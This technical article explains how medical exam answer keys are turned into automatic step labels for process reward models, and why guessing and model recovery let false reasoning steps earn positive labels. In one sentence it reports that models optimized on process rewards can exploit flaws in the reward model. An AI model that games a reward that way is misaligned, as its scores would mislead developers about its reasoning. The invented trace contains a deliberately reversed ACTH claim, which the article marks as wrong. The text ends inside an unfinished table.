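# Medical exam answer keys as the source of automatic step labels

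## Exam questions, reasoning steps and process reward models

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each step in a line of reasoning for correctness. Developers use these models to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train the language model itself. A process reward model learns from reasoning steps labeled good or bad. In medicine, these labels often come from multiple-choice exams, without a doctor reading the steps. A language model completes the reasoning from a given step several times, and a program labels that step good if the final answers match the exam's answer key.

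Labeling reasoning steps automatically from exam answer keys takes little work, but it assumes that a step leading to the right option is sound. How safe that assumption is depends partly on the exam questions.

### A question and a line of reasoning

Most questions in the English part of MedQA, a widely used collection of medical exam questions, describe a patient and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. Here is an invented question in the same style:

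> A 41-year-old woman has had four months of fatigue, nausea and weight loss, and she feels faint when she stands up. She takes no medication. Her blood pressure is 96/60 mmHg lying down and 74/48 mmHg standing. Her gums and the creases of her palms have darkened. Her blood sodium is 127 mmol/L (normal 135–145) and her potassium is 5.8 mmol/L (normal 3.5–5.0). Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
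>
> A. Primary adrenal insufficiency
> B. Secondary adrenal insufficiency
> C. Syndrome of inappropriate antidiuretic hormone secretion (SIADH)
> D. Primary hypothyroidism
>
> Answer key: A

The adrenal glands make the hormones cortisol and aldosterone. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the glands themselves fail. In the secondary form, the pituitary gland releases too little ACTH, the hormone that stimulates the adrenals to make cortisol. SIADH makes the body retain water, which dilutes the sodium, and hypothyroidism is an underactive thyroid. The three wrong options, called distractors, are all plausible because each condition can lower the sodium.

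A language model might answer with this trace, meaning a written line of reasoning split into steps:

1. The faintness on standing, low sodium and high potassium fit a lack of cortisol and aldosterone.
2. The darkened skin shows that the pituitary is releasing too little ACTH.
3. SIADH would lower the sodium but would not raise the potassium, so C is out.
4. Hypothyroidism could explain the fatigue and the low sodium, but not the dark gums or the high potassium, so D is out.
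5. Of the two adrenal disorders left, dark skin and high potassium fit the primary form. The answer is A.

Step 2 is backward. When the adrenals fail, the pituitary releases more ACTH, and the excess darkens the skin. Low ACTH indicates the secondary form, so step 2 supports option B. A doctor who believed it would misread the ACTH blood test, which distinguishes the two diseases. The trace still ends on the keyed option because step 5 uses the familiar association between dark skin and primary adrenal disease instead of the cause given in step 2.

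### MedQA and MedMCQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The questions come from real exams and mock tests, all freely available online. The English part comes from the US exam and has 12,723 questions: 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. The team classified a sample of 100 US questions and found that 98 were patient cases requiring several steps of reasoning. In the mainland Chinese sample, only 25 were, and the rest tested a single piece of knowledge.

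The team deleted one wrong option at random from each US question to stay within fair-use law, leaving four options and a 25% chance that a blind guess is right. Some researchers also report scores on a five-option version, where that chance is 20%.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, with 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests for them. The questions span 21 subjects, from pharmacology to surgery, and come with written explanations. They are also much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 117 in English MedQA. Many ask for a single fact, so they require less step-by-step reasoning.

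The way Pal and colleagues divided the data also matters for anyone who wants labels from it. They reserved the real exam questions for development and testing and put the mock tests into the training set, all 182,822 questions of it. A developer who labels steps with MedMCQA's training questions is therefore relying on keys from the writers of practice tests. (Keys can be wrong in both datasets.)

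Neither collection is hard for current models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured best scores of 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of MedQA's US test questions right.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model learns from final answers alone. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one on grade-school mathematics by labeling every step of a solution correct if the final answer matched the reference and incorrect if it didn't. For their process reward model, they asked people to find the first major mistake in each solution. They labeled every step before the mistake correct, and the mistake and everything after it incorrect.

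The outcome rule marks all five steps of the adrenal trace as correct because the trace ends on A. The process rule marks step 1 correct and steps 2 to 5 incorrect. Other teams judge each step separately, in which case only step 2 is incorrect. "Step label" can therefore mean either "the reasoning is correct so far" or "this step is correct", and papers don't always emphasize the difference.

Training is the same whichever meaning the labels have. If yᵢ is the label of step i (1 for good, 0 for bad) and rᵢ is the model's score for it, between 0 and 1, then training adjusts the model to reduce

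L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ].

Suppose the model gives step 2 a score of 0.9. The step adds about 0.11 to the loss if its label is 1 and about 2.3 if its label is 0. A wrong label of 1 therefore pushes the model toward approving reversed physiology during training, and the loss formula has no term for whether the label is correct.

Good step labels are worth having. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. They tested their reward models on recent science and mathematics exams, where each model chose from 100 sampled solutions per question. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. Because the step labels came from people and covered mathematics, the result doesn't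 show that labels from an exam key would do as well.

### Two uses, and how step scores become one score

The first use is choosing among sampled answers. The simplest method, self-consistency, needs no reward model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, which samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common answer. If eight traces for the adrenal question end in A, A, A, A, A, B, B and D, the answer is A. In best-of-N, a reward model scores each of N sampled solutions, and the highest-scoring one is chosen, however few others agree with it. A hybrid adds up the reward scores of all the traces that share an answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

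The hybrid looks like the safest of these in medicine. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a medical process reward model on step labels from a language model that consulted retrieved medical documents. Their system scored 76.8% on four-option MedQA with best-of-N and 79.2% with the hybrid. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a different reward model on 64 sampled traces per question, with three answering models and two datasets. Best-of-N did worse than plain self-consistency in five of the six combinations. Weighting the votes by reward score beat plain self-consistency in all six, but by at most 1.1 percentage points.

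Process reward models can also be used in training. Yun and colleagues sampled several traces for each training question, ranked them by reward score and fine-tuned the answering model on the top ones. Reinforcement learning can also use the scores directly as rewards. Either way, mistakes in the step labels can have a wider effect than they do in answer selection, because the answering model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimized directly on process rewards can exploit systematic flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better.

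Both uses usually need a single number for the whole trace, and a common choice is the score of its weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that one error invalidates an entire mathematical proof, however good the other lines are. The same reasoning applies to a diagnosis that depends on a chain of inferences. The choice of rule can change which trace scores higher. Suppose a reward model gives the five steps of the adrenal trace 0.95, 0.15, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and gives every step of a sound but less confidently scored trace 0.70.

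| Rule for the whole trace | Adrenal trace with the bad step 2 | Sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The minimum and the product prefer the sound trace. The mean and the last step prefer the one with the reversed physiology.

In practice, though, the minimum isn't clearly better than the alternatives. Yun and colleagues credit it to Lightman and colleagues, who preferred the product because it did slightly better on their mathematics test (78.2% against 77.6%), but noted that it slightly penalizes long solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* kept the minimum on principle, although the mean did slightly better in its experiments.

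*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that rating a whole solution by its lowest step score makes sense if each score means "this step is correct". When the labels come from finishing the reasoning and checking the answer, a step's score means something closer to "from here, the model will probably get the answer right". For reward models trained on such labels, the last step's score worked clearly better than the minimum or the product of the step scores. The minimum and the product worked better for those trained on labels from people or from a judging model. So a score learned from an answer key measures something different from step correctness, even if the labels are accurate.

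### Why developers turn to the answer key

Expert labels are expensive. In *MedPAIR* (2025), medical students and other trainees took about 3.3 minutes to answer each exam question and mark its relevant sentences. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. At that speed and the US rate, one pass through MedQA's 10,178 English training questions would take about 550 hours and cost about $110,000. Labeling 16 traces per question, the number that Yun and colleagues sampled, would cost about $1.8 million. These estimates are rough and probably low, since judging a chain of medical inferences is harder than marking relevant sentences.

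Costly expert labels are also imperfect. Zheng and colleagues had 86 physicians review reasoning chains. On a subset that physicians independently labeled twice, the two labels for a step agreed 84.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.69. This is decent agreement, but the labels still differed on about one step in seven.

In mathematics and programming, software can do much of the checking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can compare an answer with a known solution, or run code against tests, without a person looking at each response. Software can also confirm that 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 14. No comparable symbolic checker exists for the claim that darkened skin means too little ACTH.

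Even the final answer is awkward to check when it is free text. "Addison disease" and "primary adrenal insufficiency" name the same condition, but a program that compares strings would mark one wrong if the answer key used the other. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, found exact matching impractical in medicine for this reason. Multiple choice removes the problem because the program only has to compare letters.

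Chen and colleagues built their training data on exam questions because there are many of them and they are typically objective and accurate. They took 192,000 questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. They also noted that a short list of options makes it easy for a model to guess correctly without proper reasoning.

### What the key leaves out

An answer key records which option is correct but not how to reach it. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model gets the same exam mark whether it reasons through the case, recognizes the answer among the options or remembers the question from its training data. Step labels drawn from the key have the same limitation, which is more serious for them because they are meant to evaluate the reasoning.

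In a medical example from Zheng and colleagues, step 5 of a test chain cites a result for alpha-fetoprotein, a tumor marker, that appears nowhere in the case. Steps 8 and 9 build on the invented result, and the chain then picks the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. The researchers planted this error to test reward models, so the example shows that a chain can reach a right answer while relying on fabricated evidence, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

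The evidence on how often correct answers come with wrong steps is from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. When people checked the solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These estimates are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. The answers in that dataset were whole numbers, which are harder to guess than the one right option out of four on a medical exam question.

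## How an answer key is turned into step labels

The method for labeling steps from final answers comes from mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Math-Shepherd* because paying people to label steps was too expensive. They defined the quality of a reasoning step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by playing the game out from it many times. Developers of medical models use the same method with an exam's keyed option in place of a numerical answer.

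### From traces to labels

First, a language model writes several traces for each question, and the developer splits each trace into steps. Splitting at line breaks is easy, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noted in *GenPRM* that it can divide the reasoning too finely. They started each response with "Step 1:" so that the model would number its own steps.

Each step has a prefix, which is the question plus all the steps up to and including that one. A completing model, which can be the same model that wrote the trace, continues the reasoning from the prefix several times. Each continuation, called a rollout, runs to a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the key.

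There are two common ways to turn the comparison into a label. If N is the number of rollouts from a prefix, aⱼ is the answer of rollout j and a* is the keyed option, then

Hard label: y = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one rollout, and y = 0 otherwise.

Soft label: y = (number of rollouts with aⱼ = a*) / N.

Suppose a completing model produces eight rollouts from each prefix of the adrenal trace, with these invented results:

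| Prefix ends with | Rollouts reaching A | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 6 of 8 | | |
| Step 1: lack of cortisol and aldosterone | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Step 2: reversed claim about ACTH | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Step 3: SIADH ruled out | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Step 4: hypothyroidism ruled out | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Step 5: answer A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.000 |

All five steps receive a positive hard label, including the false one. The soft label drops at step 2, but step 3, which is sound, also gets a mediocre score because the false claim is still in the prefix.

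The reward model then trains on either kind of label with the cross-entropy loss given earlier. Wang and colleagues used hard labels because they fit ordinary language-model training, with the model predicting one of two tokens that mean "has potential" and "no potential". *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), also on mathematics, uses the soft label as the target.

The choice between soft and hard labels affects the score the reward model learns, because cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the average label. If each rollout from a prefix has probability q of reaching the key, training on soft labels moves the prefix's score toward q, and training on hard labels moves it toward 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, where N is the number of rollouts. With q = 0.5 and eight rollouts, the scores are 0.5 and 0.996.

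The method takes a lot of computing but no expert time. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and ran eight rollouts per step, which gave them about 170,000 labeled solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. When their reward model chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B, it got 93.3% of the grade-school test problems right, compared with 88.2% for self-consistency. Labeling MedQA's English training questions on a similar scale, with 16 five-step traces per question and eight rollouts per step, would take about 6.5 million rollouts.

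### What the labels estimate

Both labels are built on one probability, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines as

qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s₁, …, sₜ),

where x is the problem and s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far. The soft label is an estimate of qₜ from a small sample. The hard label only records whether the sample contained a success.

The definition of qₜ doesn't include whether step t is true. A false step can have a high qₜ if the rollouts ignore or correct it, as half of them do after step 2 in the table, and a true step can have a low qₜ if the rest of the problem is hard. qₜ also depends on the model that completes the solution, which, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, makes mistakes of its own.

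The direct checks cited here of how much the difference matters in practice come from mathematics. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, and the best hard labels agreed with them 86% of the time. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement on competition mathematics. Across seven completing models, hard labels matched human labels 61% to 67% of the time, so about one label in three was wrong.

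### MedS3, a medical version

*MedS3* (Jiang, Liao et al., 2026) adapted the method to medicine. It first appeared in January 2025 and was published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. The system starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and about 8,000 seed questions from 16 medical datasets. Some of the questions are exam questions, and others cover tasks such as diagnosis or checking health claims.

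Instead of labeling finished traces, the system grows a tree of possible traces for each question. Each node is a reasoning step, and the path from the root to a node is a prefix. The search repeats four operations:

1. It selects a node, favoring those with high values and those it has seldom visited.
2. It extends the reasoning with several alternative next steps. If the node's value is already at least 0.9, the model writes straight through to an answer, and if a finished trace is wrong, the model gets one chance to reflect on it.
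3. It estimates a new node's value with rollouts. At depth k the budget is max(3, 15/k), so a first step gets 15 rollouts, a third step gets 5, and every step from the fifth onward gets 3. The model must answer directly in these rollouts, without reasoning further.
4. It updates the values of the nodes on the path back to the root. Each node's new value is the average of its old value and the visit-weighted mean value of its children. A node at 0.2 with a single child at 0.4 moves to 0.3.

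A diagram in the paper illustrates the third operation with a question about which test would confirm a 71-year-old man's diagnosis. The key is C, CT angiography. After two reasoning steps, the five direct answers are C, D, E, C and E, so the node's value is 0.4.

The search normally stops once a tree has more than three correct answers. Jiang and colleagues then discard trees whose finished traces are all correct or all wrong, because these would push the labels to one extreme. They also filter the questions beforehand, dropping any that the model always gets right and limiting those it never gets right to a third of the total. They run the cycle twice, fine-tuning the answering model in between, and train the reward model on data from the second round.

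### The dual-sided label

Jiang and colleagues were aware that a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. Their label therefore considers whether a step made success less likely. If vᵢ is the value of step i after the search, the label is

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − β · max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉ if vᵢ < vᵢ₋₁,

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ⌉ otherwise.

The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number, and β is a constant that the researchers set to 1. The rule is "dual-sided" because it compares the values before and after the step. Here are three cases, using the shares in the adrenal table as the values:

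- **The value rises.** Step 1 takes it from 0.75 to 0.875. There is no penalty, and 0.875 rounds up to 1.
- **The value falls and partly recovers.** Step 2 takes it from 0.875 to 0.5, and step 3 brings it back to 0.625. The penalty is 0.875 − 0.625 = 0.25, which leaves 0.25. This rounds up to 1, so the reversed physiology gets a good label.
- **The value falls and keeps falling.** Suppose step 3 had taken it down to 0.25 instead. The penalty would be 0.625, leaving −0.125, which rounds up to 0. Only now does step 2 get a bad label.

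Rounding up makes the rule lenient, because any adjusted value above zero becomes 1. A step that lowers the value gets a 0 only if its own value is zero or if vᵢ + vᵢ₊₁ is at most vᵢ₋₁. A false step that leaves the value unchanged isn't penalized.

The rest of the paper supports the formula as printed, even though Jiang and colleagues call the label "soft". The rounding-up brackets are in both the preprint and the AAAI version. The AAAI text marks a step incorrect if its adjusted value "falls below zero", and the training examples in its diagram have only 0s and 1s as labels. "Soft" seems to describe the values that go into the rule, since the resulting label is yes-or-no. Anyone reusing the released code should still confirm that it rounds the same way.

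### Does the rule help?

Jiang and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of label and had each choose the best of 32 sampled traces. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Labels for the reward model | Average of 11 tests | MedQA (five options) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 68.40 | 67.09 | 61.56 |
| Ordinary hard label | 69.98 | 68.97 | 65.67 |
| Hard dual-sided label from earlier work | 70.93 | 66.77 | 63.78 |
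| MedS3's dual-sided label | 73.10 | 72.97 | 67.32 |

The first row shows the answering model alone, without a choice among 32 traces, so the fairest comparison is among the other three rows. MedS3's label beats the ordinary hard label by 3.1 points on average and by 4.0 points on MedQA. The other dual-sided label does worse on MedQA than using no reward model, so a dual-sided label doesn't guarantee an improvement.

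The averages call for some caution because every one of the 11 tests counts equally, however small. Judging by the scores, the drug-dose test has only 23 questions. Using MedS3's label instead of the ordinary hard label gave one more correct answer on that test, which accounts for about 0.4 of the 3.1-point difference.

More importantly, the table measures only final answers. It shows that a reward model trained on MedS3's labels is better at picking answers, which is some evidence that the labels are better, but a reward model could also improve by getting better at predicting the answer key. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the finished system's reasoning for medical reasonableness, coherence and explainability, and the system scored higher than three other medical or reasoning models. That test compared whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the label rule.

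### How many rollouts, and what threshold

More rollouts make a soft label more precise. Its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.5, that is 0.29 with three rollouts, 0.18 with eight and 0.04 with 128. Three rollouts can produce only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so a drop of 1/3 between two late steps in a MedS3 tree could easily be noise. Averaging values back up the tree reduces this noise somewhat. Jiang and colleagues use fewer rollouts at deeper steps because they expect a long line of reasoning to settle the answer.

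Hard labels behave differently, because every extra rollout gives a bad step another chance to pass. If a completing model recovers from a certain false step 10% of the time, the step gets a good label 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. Multiple choice makes this worse, since a rollout can also match the key by guessing. When *Math-Shepherd* compared automatic labels with hand-labeled steps, hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and got worse with more, which Wang and colleagues attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Even so, reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

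Zhao and colleagues used many more rollouts and a stricter threshold. They ran 128 rollouts per step on problems the model rarely solved, 64 on problems of medium difficulty and 32 on easy ones. They then divided the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labeled the step good if the ratio was at least 0.8. With the invented numbers in the adrenal table, step 2 has a ratio of 0.5/0.875 = 0.57 and gets a bad label, while the other four steps have ratios above 1. This is the only rule so far that singles out the false step in that table.

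The measured benefit was smaller than that example might suggest. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, the 0.8 threshold scored 75.2, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3. A sound step often barely changes the chance of success, so sampling noise alone will push the ratio below 1 for many sound steps. Zhao and colleagues discarded about half of their data because a judging model disagreed with the labels, which may have hidden some of the difference between thresholds.

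### Direct answers or further reasoning

The completing model in *Math-Shepherd* generates further reasoning before its answer, while the one in MedS3 must answer immediately. Direct answers take much less compute. They also give the model less opportunity to correct a false step, so they should reflect more closely what the written steps have established.

However, direct answers are a poor test of early steps. After step 1 of the adrenal trace, a model that has to answer immediately may pick the diagnosis it associates with the question, regardless of the step. An early step that sets up a long argument will look useless if the model can't complete the argument without writing it out. Direct answering is therefore more informative near the end of a trace, which is also where MedS3 uses the fewest rollouts.

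A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each option's letter. When the answer is a single letter, we can therefore read the exact probability of the letter in the answer key from the model's output, instead of estimating it by sampling 15 direct answers.

### Which model should complete the reasoning?

If the model completing the solution is weak, it often fails to reach the correct answer even from sound steps, so those steps are labeled as bad. Yun and colleagues criticized medical labels made from rollouts for this reason. A strong model can recover from unsound steps, which are then labeled as good. There's no obvious level of ability that avoids both problems.

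Using 2023 models on grade-school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that larger completing models gave better labels. Xie and colleagues tested newer models on harder problems, and size no longer helped in the same way. Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model agreed with people 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for a general model with 32 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that the older models' main weakness was failing to reach the correct answer from sound steps, which greater ability fixes.

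To test the role of recovery, Xie and colleagues also had a judging model look for rollouts that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. This raised the labels' accuracy from 61% to 71% for a general model with 7 billion parameters. Recovery was evidently a large source of error, though most of the wrong labels remained.

In medicine, models have become more likely to recover from a bad step and still reach the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind MedS3, got 61.5% of five-option MedQA questions right in Jiang and colleagues' tests, while leading models now get about 95% on the four-option version. The 95% is an average over questions, so a leading model probably answers most of them correctly nearly every time and a few of them wrongly nearly every time. On both kinds of question, rollouts from a good step and a bad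 step will mostly have the same outcome, so the labels will contain little information about the steps.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) quantifies this loss using a simple logistic model. In the model, the expected learning signal from a step is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of a good label. The signal is largest at q = 0.5 and about a fifth as large at q = 0.95.

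A developer can restore some contrast by using a weaker completing model, direct answers or harder questions. Jiang and colleagues filter for harder questions by keeping only those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, but this leaves fewer usable questions when the model is stronger.

### Labels without rollouts

Some newer methods measure how much a step changes the chance of a right answer, instead of how high the chance is afterwards. *PRInTS* (2025), which deals with models that search for information over many steps, calculates this "information gain" by subtracting the rollout success rate before a step from the rate after it. Step 2 of the adrenal trace would score 0.5 − 0.875 = −0.375.

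Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do without most of the rollouts by reading the model's probabilities directly. For a question q, a step s, the right answer A and M wrong answers B₁ to B_M, their score is

r = log [p(A | q, s) / p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σₘ log [p(Bₘ | q, s) / p(Bₘ | q)].

The first term is positive if the step makes the right answer more likely. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the average change in log probability for the wrong answers. Lee and colleagues worked on mathematics, so they had to generate plausible wrong answers, but medical exam questions already include them. Suppose step 2 lowers the probability of A, the right answer, from 0.7 to 0.5, raises that of B from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves C and D at 0.05 each. The first term is log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34, the second is log(0.4/0.2)/3 = 0.23,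 and the score is −0.57. Lee and colleagues rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and use them as soft labels.

Their method took 84% less time than eight rollouts per step and generated 98% fewer tokens. The reward models were also better at finding errors, scoring 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step error detection, compared with 38.8 for ordinary rollout labels. Part of the gain may come simply from measuring change, since a rollout method that added the change in success rate scored 49.6. The probabilities were noisy for early steps, when the model was still far from an answer. Using rollouts for the first step and probabilities for the rest raised the score to 60.7 and still took 70% less time than using rollouts throughout.

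These scores still depend on the key and on whether the step affects the model's answer. If the dark skin has already led the model to choose A, the reversed claim about ACTH may leave all four probabilities unchanged. The step containing that claim would then score zero, the same as a step that repeats the patient's age.

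## How often guessing earns a step a positive label

A completing model that picks one of n options at random matches the key with probability 1/n, the chance rate. A step gets a good hard label if at least one rollout matches the key (a hit), so several random guesses can easily earn the step that label.

### The chance of at least one lucky hit

A random guess misses with probability 1 − 1/n. If the guesses are independent, all L of them miss with probability (1 − 1/n)ᴸ, so

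P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴸ.

The last column of this table shows the same calculation for a free-text answer that the model guesses 1% of the time.

| Rollouts | Ten options | Five options | Four options | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 67.2% | 76.3% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 83.2% | 90.0% | 7.7% |
| 15 | 79.4% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 14.0% |

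Jiang and colleagues used five-option MedQA questions and ran 15 rollouts from each first step. If the model guessed blindly after that step, a hard label would still be positive 96.5% of the time, so it would carry almost no information about the step.

MedS3's own label isn't a plain hard label, but it rounds any positive value up to 1, so lucky hits get through it too. Suppose the model guesses blindly after each of the first five steps of a trace, and that the question alone has a value of 0.20. With MedS3's smaller budgets for deeper steps rounded down to whole numbers, the results might be:

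| Step | Hits | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 15 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1 |

The model's answer matched the key in 7 of 33 rollouts, or 21%, which is about the average for random guessing. Yet every step gets a good label. Only step 2 lowers the value, and it is not penalized because the value returns to 0.20 after step 3.

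The penalty for a falling value generally filters out few lucky hits. If three consecutive steps get three rollouts each and the model guesses throughout, the middle step earns a good label 45.1% of the time, compared with 48.8% under a plain hard label. Both figures use the raw rollout results. MedS3's search also averages later values into earlier ones, so a step whose own rollouts all missed can still get a positive value because a later step's rollouts hit by luck.

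### How many positive labels are false

The effect on a whole set of labels depends on how many steps are unsound. Take 1,000 steps, half of them sound. Suppose rollouts from sound steps reach the key 80% of the time, and rollouts from unsound steps reach it 20% of the time, by guessing among five options. With three rollouts per step:

- A sound step gets a good label with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, which makes 496 of the 500.
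- An unsound step gets a good label with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which makes 244 of the 500.

Of the 740 positive labels, 244 (33%) are false. If the model instead has to write a free-text answer, which it guesses correctly 1% of the time, only about 15 unsound steps get a positive label, and about 3% of the positive labels are false.

More rollouts make the hard labels worse. With 15 rollouts per step, 49% of the positive labels are false for questions with five options, and 12% are false for free-text questions. At 49%, the labels are hardly better than labeling every step as good.

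The share of false labels would be lower if unsound steps were rarer. If only one step in ten is unsound, three rollouts on five-option questions give 5% false positives. This lower figure is partly misleading, because nearly half of the unsound steps still get a positive label. A reward model meant to spot errors would therefore be trained with nearly half of its examples of errors marked as correct.

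The free-text figure is also somewhat too favorable, because it rests on the assumption that sound steps still succeed 80% of the time without answer options. If their success rate fell to 50%, more than 60 of the 500 sound steps, instead of 4, would get a bad label.

### Correcting for guessing

Exam designers have a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a student knows the answer with probability c and otherwise guesses uniformly. The student's success rate is v = c + (1 − c)/n, and solving for c gives

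c = (v − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

On a five-option question, this turns a soft label of 0.2 into 0 and one of 0.6 into 0.5, and leaves 1 unchanged.

The correction is equivalent to negative marking, one of six alternative scoring schemes that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested on 31 language models. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) points and an abstention scores zero, so a blind guess also scores zero on average. If no rollout abstains, a step's corrected label is the average score of its rollouts under this scheme. A developer could also let rollouts abstain, but how much guessing this would prevent depends on the model. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while the weaker Command-R+ often did.

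The correction removes the average effect of guessing from a soft label but not the sampling noise. With five options, it makes the noise 25% larger because it divides by 0.8. Guessing can still earn many good labels if the developer then converts the corrected values to hard labels. Suppose a program marks a step good whenever its corrected value is above zero, which happens when v is above 0.2. With three rollouts, a single hit gives v = 0.33, so blind guessing earns a good label 48.8% of the time. With five rollouts it needs at least two hits, which happens 26.3% of the time, and with 15 it needs at least four, which happens 35.2% of the time.

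A bigger problem is that language models don't guess uniformly. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber's *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reviews evidence that models favor certain option letters and positions. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), Guo, Ge and colleagues measured such a preference on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects and whose questions mostly have ten options. They spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J and sampled eight responses per question. Models they had trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten-option questions chose the letters almost evenly.

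Suppose a model that is guessing picks A half the time and E 5% of the time. With three rollouts, an unsound step gets a good hard label 87.5% of the time if the key is A and 14.3% of the time if it's E. The correction subtracts 0.2 in both cases. Shuffling the options before each rollout would bring the average success rate back to 1/n for a model that guesses by letter or position. The developer would also have to change any letters mentioned in the steps already written, such as the C that step 3 of the adrenal trace rules out.

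Rollouts from the same prefix also tend to agree because they all continue the same text, so all 15 may choose the same wrong diagnosis. The soft label is then 0 and the corrected label is −0.25, which cannot be a probability of knowing the answer.

Agreement among rollouts also changes the earlier arithmetic. If the model picks one of five options at random after each unsound step and repeats it in every rollout, one unsound step in five gets a perfect score and the rest get zero, however many rollouts there are. The average success rate is still 20%, but only 20% of unsound steps get a good hard label, compared with 48.8% for 3 independent guesses or 96.5% for 15. So 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴸ is an upper limit for unsound steps whose average success rate is 1/n. That average can exceed 1/n if weak distractors are easy to reject.

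Another option is to make guessing harder. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which tests models on visual tasks, replaced five-option questions with one yes-or-no question per option and gave credit only if all five answers were right. Random answers then succeed 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time. If a developer did the same in rollouts, the chance of at least one lucky success in three rollouts would fall from 48.8% to 9.1%, but each rollout would need five answers. The method may also suit medical exams poorly, because many questions ask for the *most* likely diagnosis, and a distractor can be a reasonable possibility when considered alone.

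### How many hits rule out chance

Developers can also require more hits than guessing would plausibly produce. At a 5% significance level, the threshold is the smallest number of hits that a blind guesser would reach less than 5% of the time. The last column gives the share of sound steps that would pass on a five-option question if their rollouts succeed 80% of the time.

| Rollouts | Hits needed, five options | Hits needed, four options | Sound steps that pass |
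|---|---|---|---|
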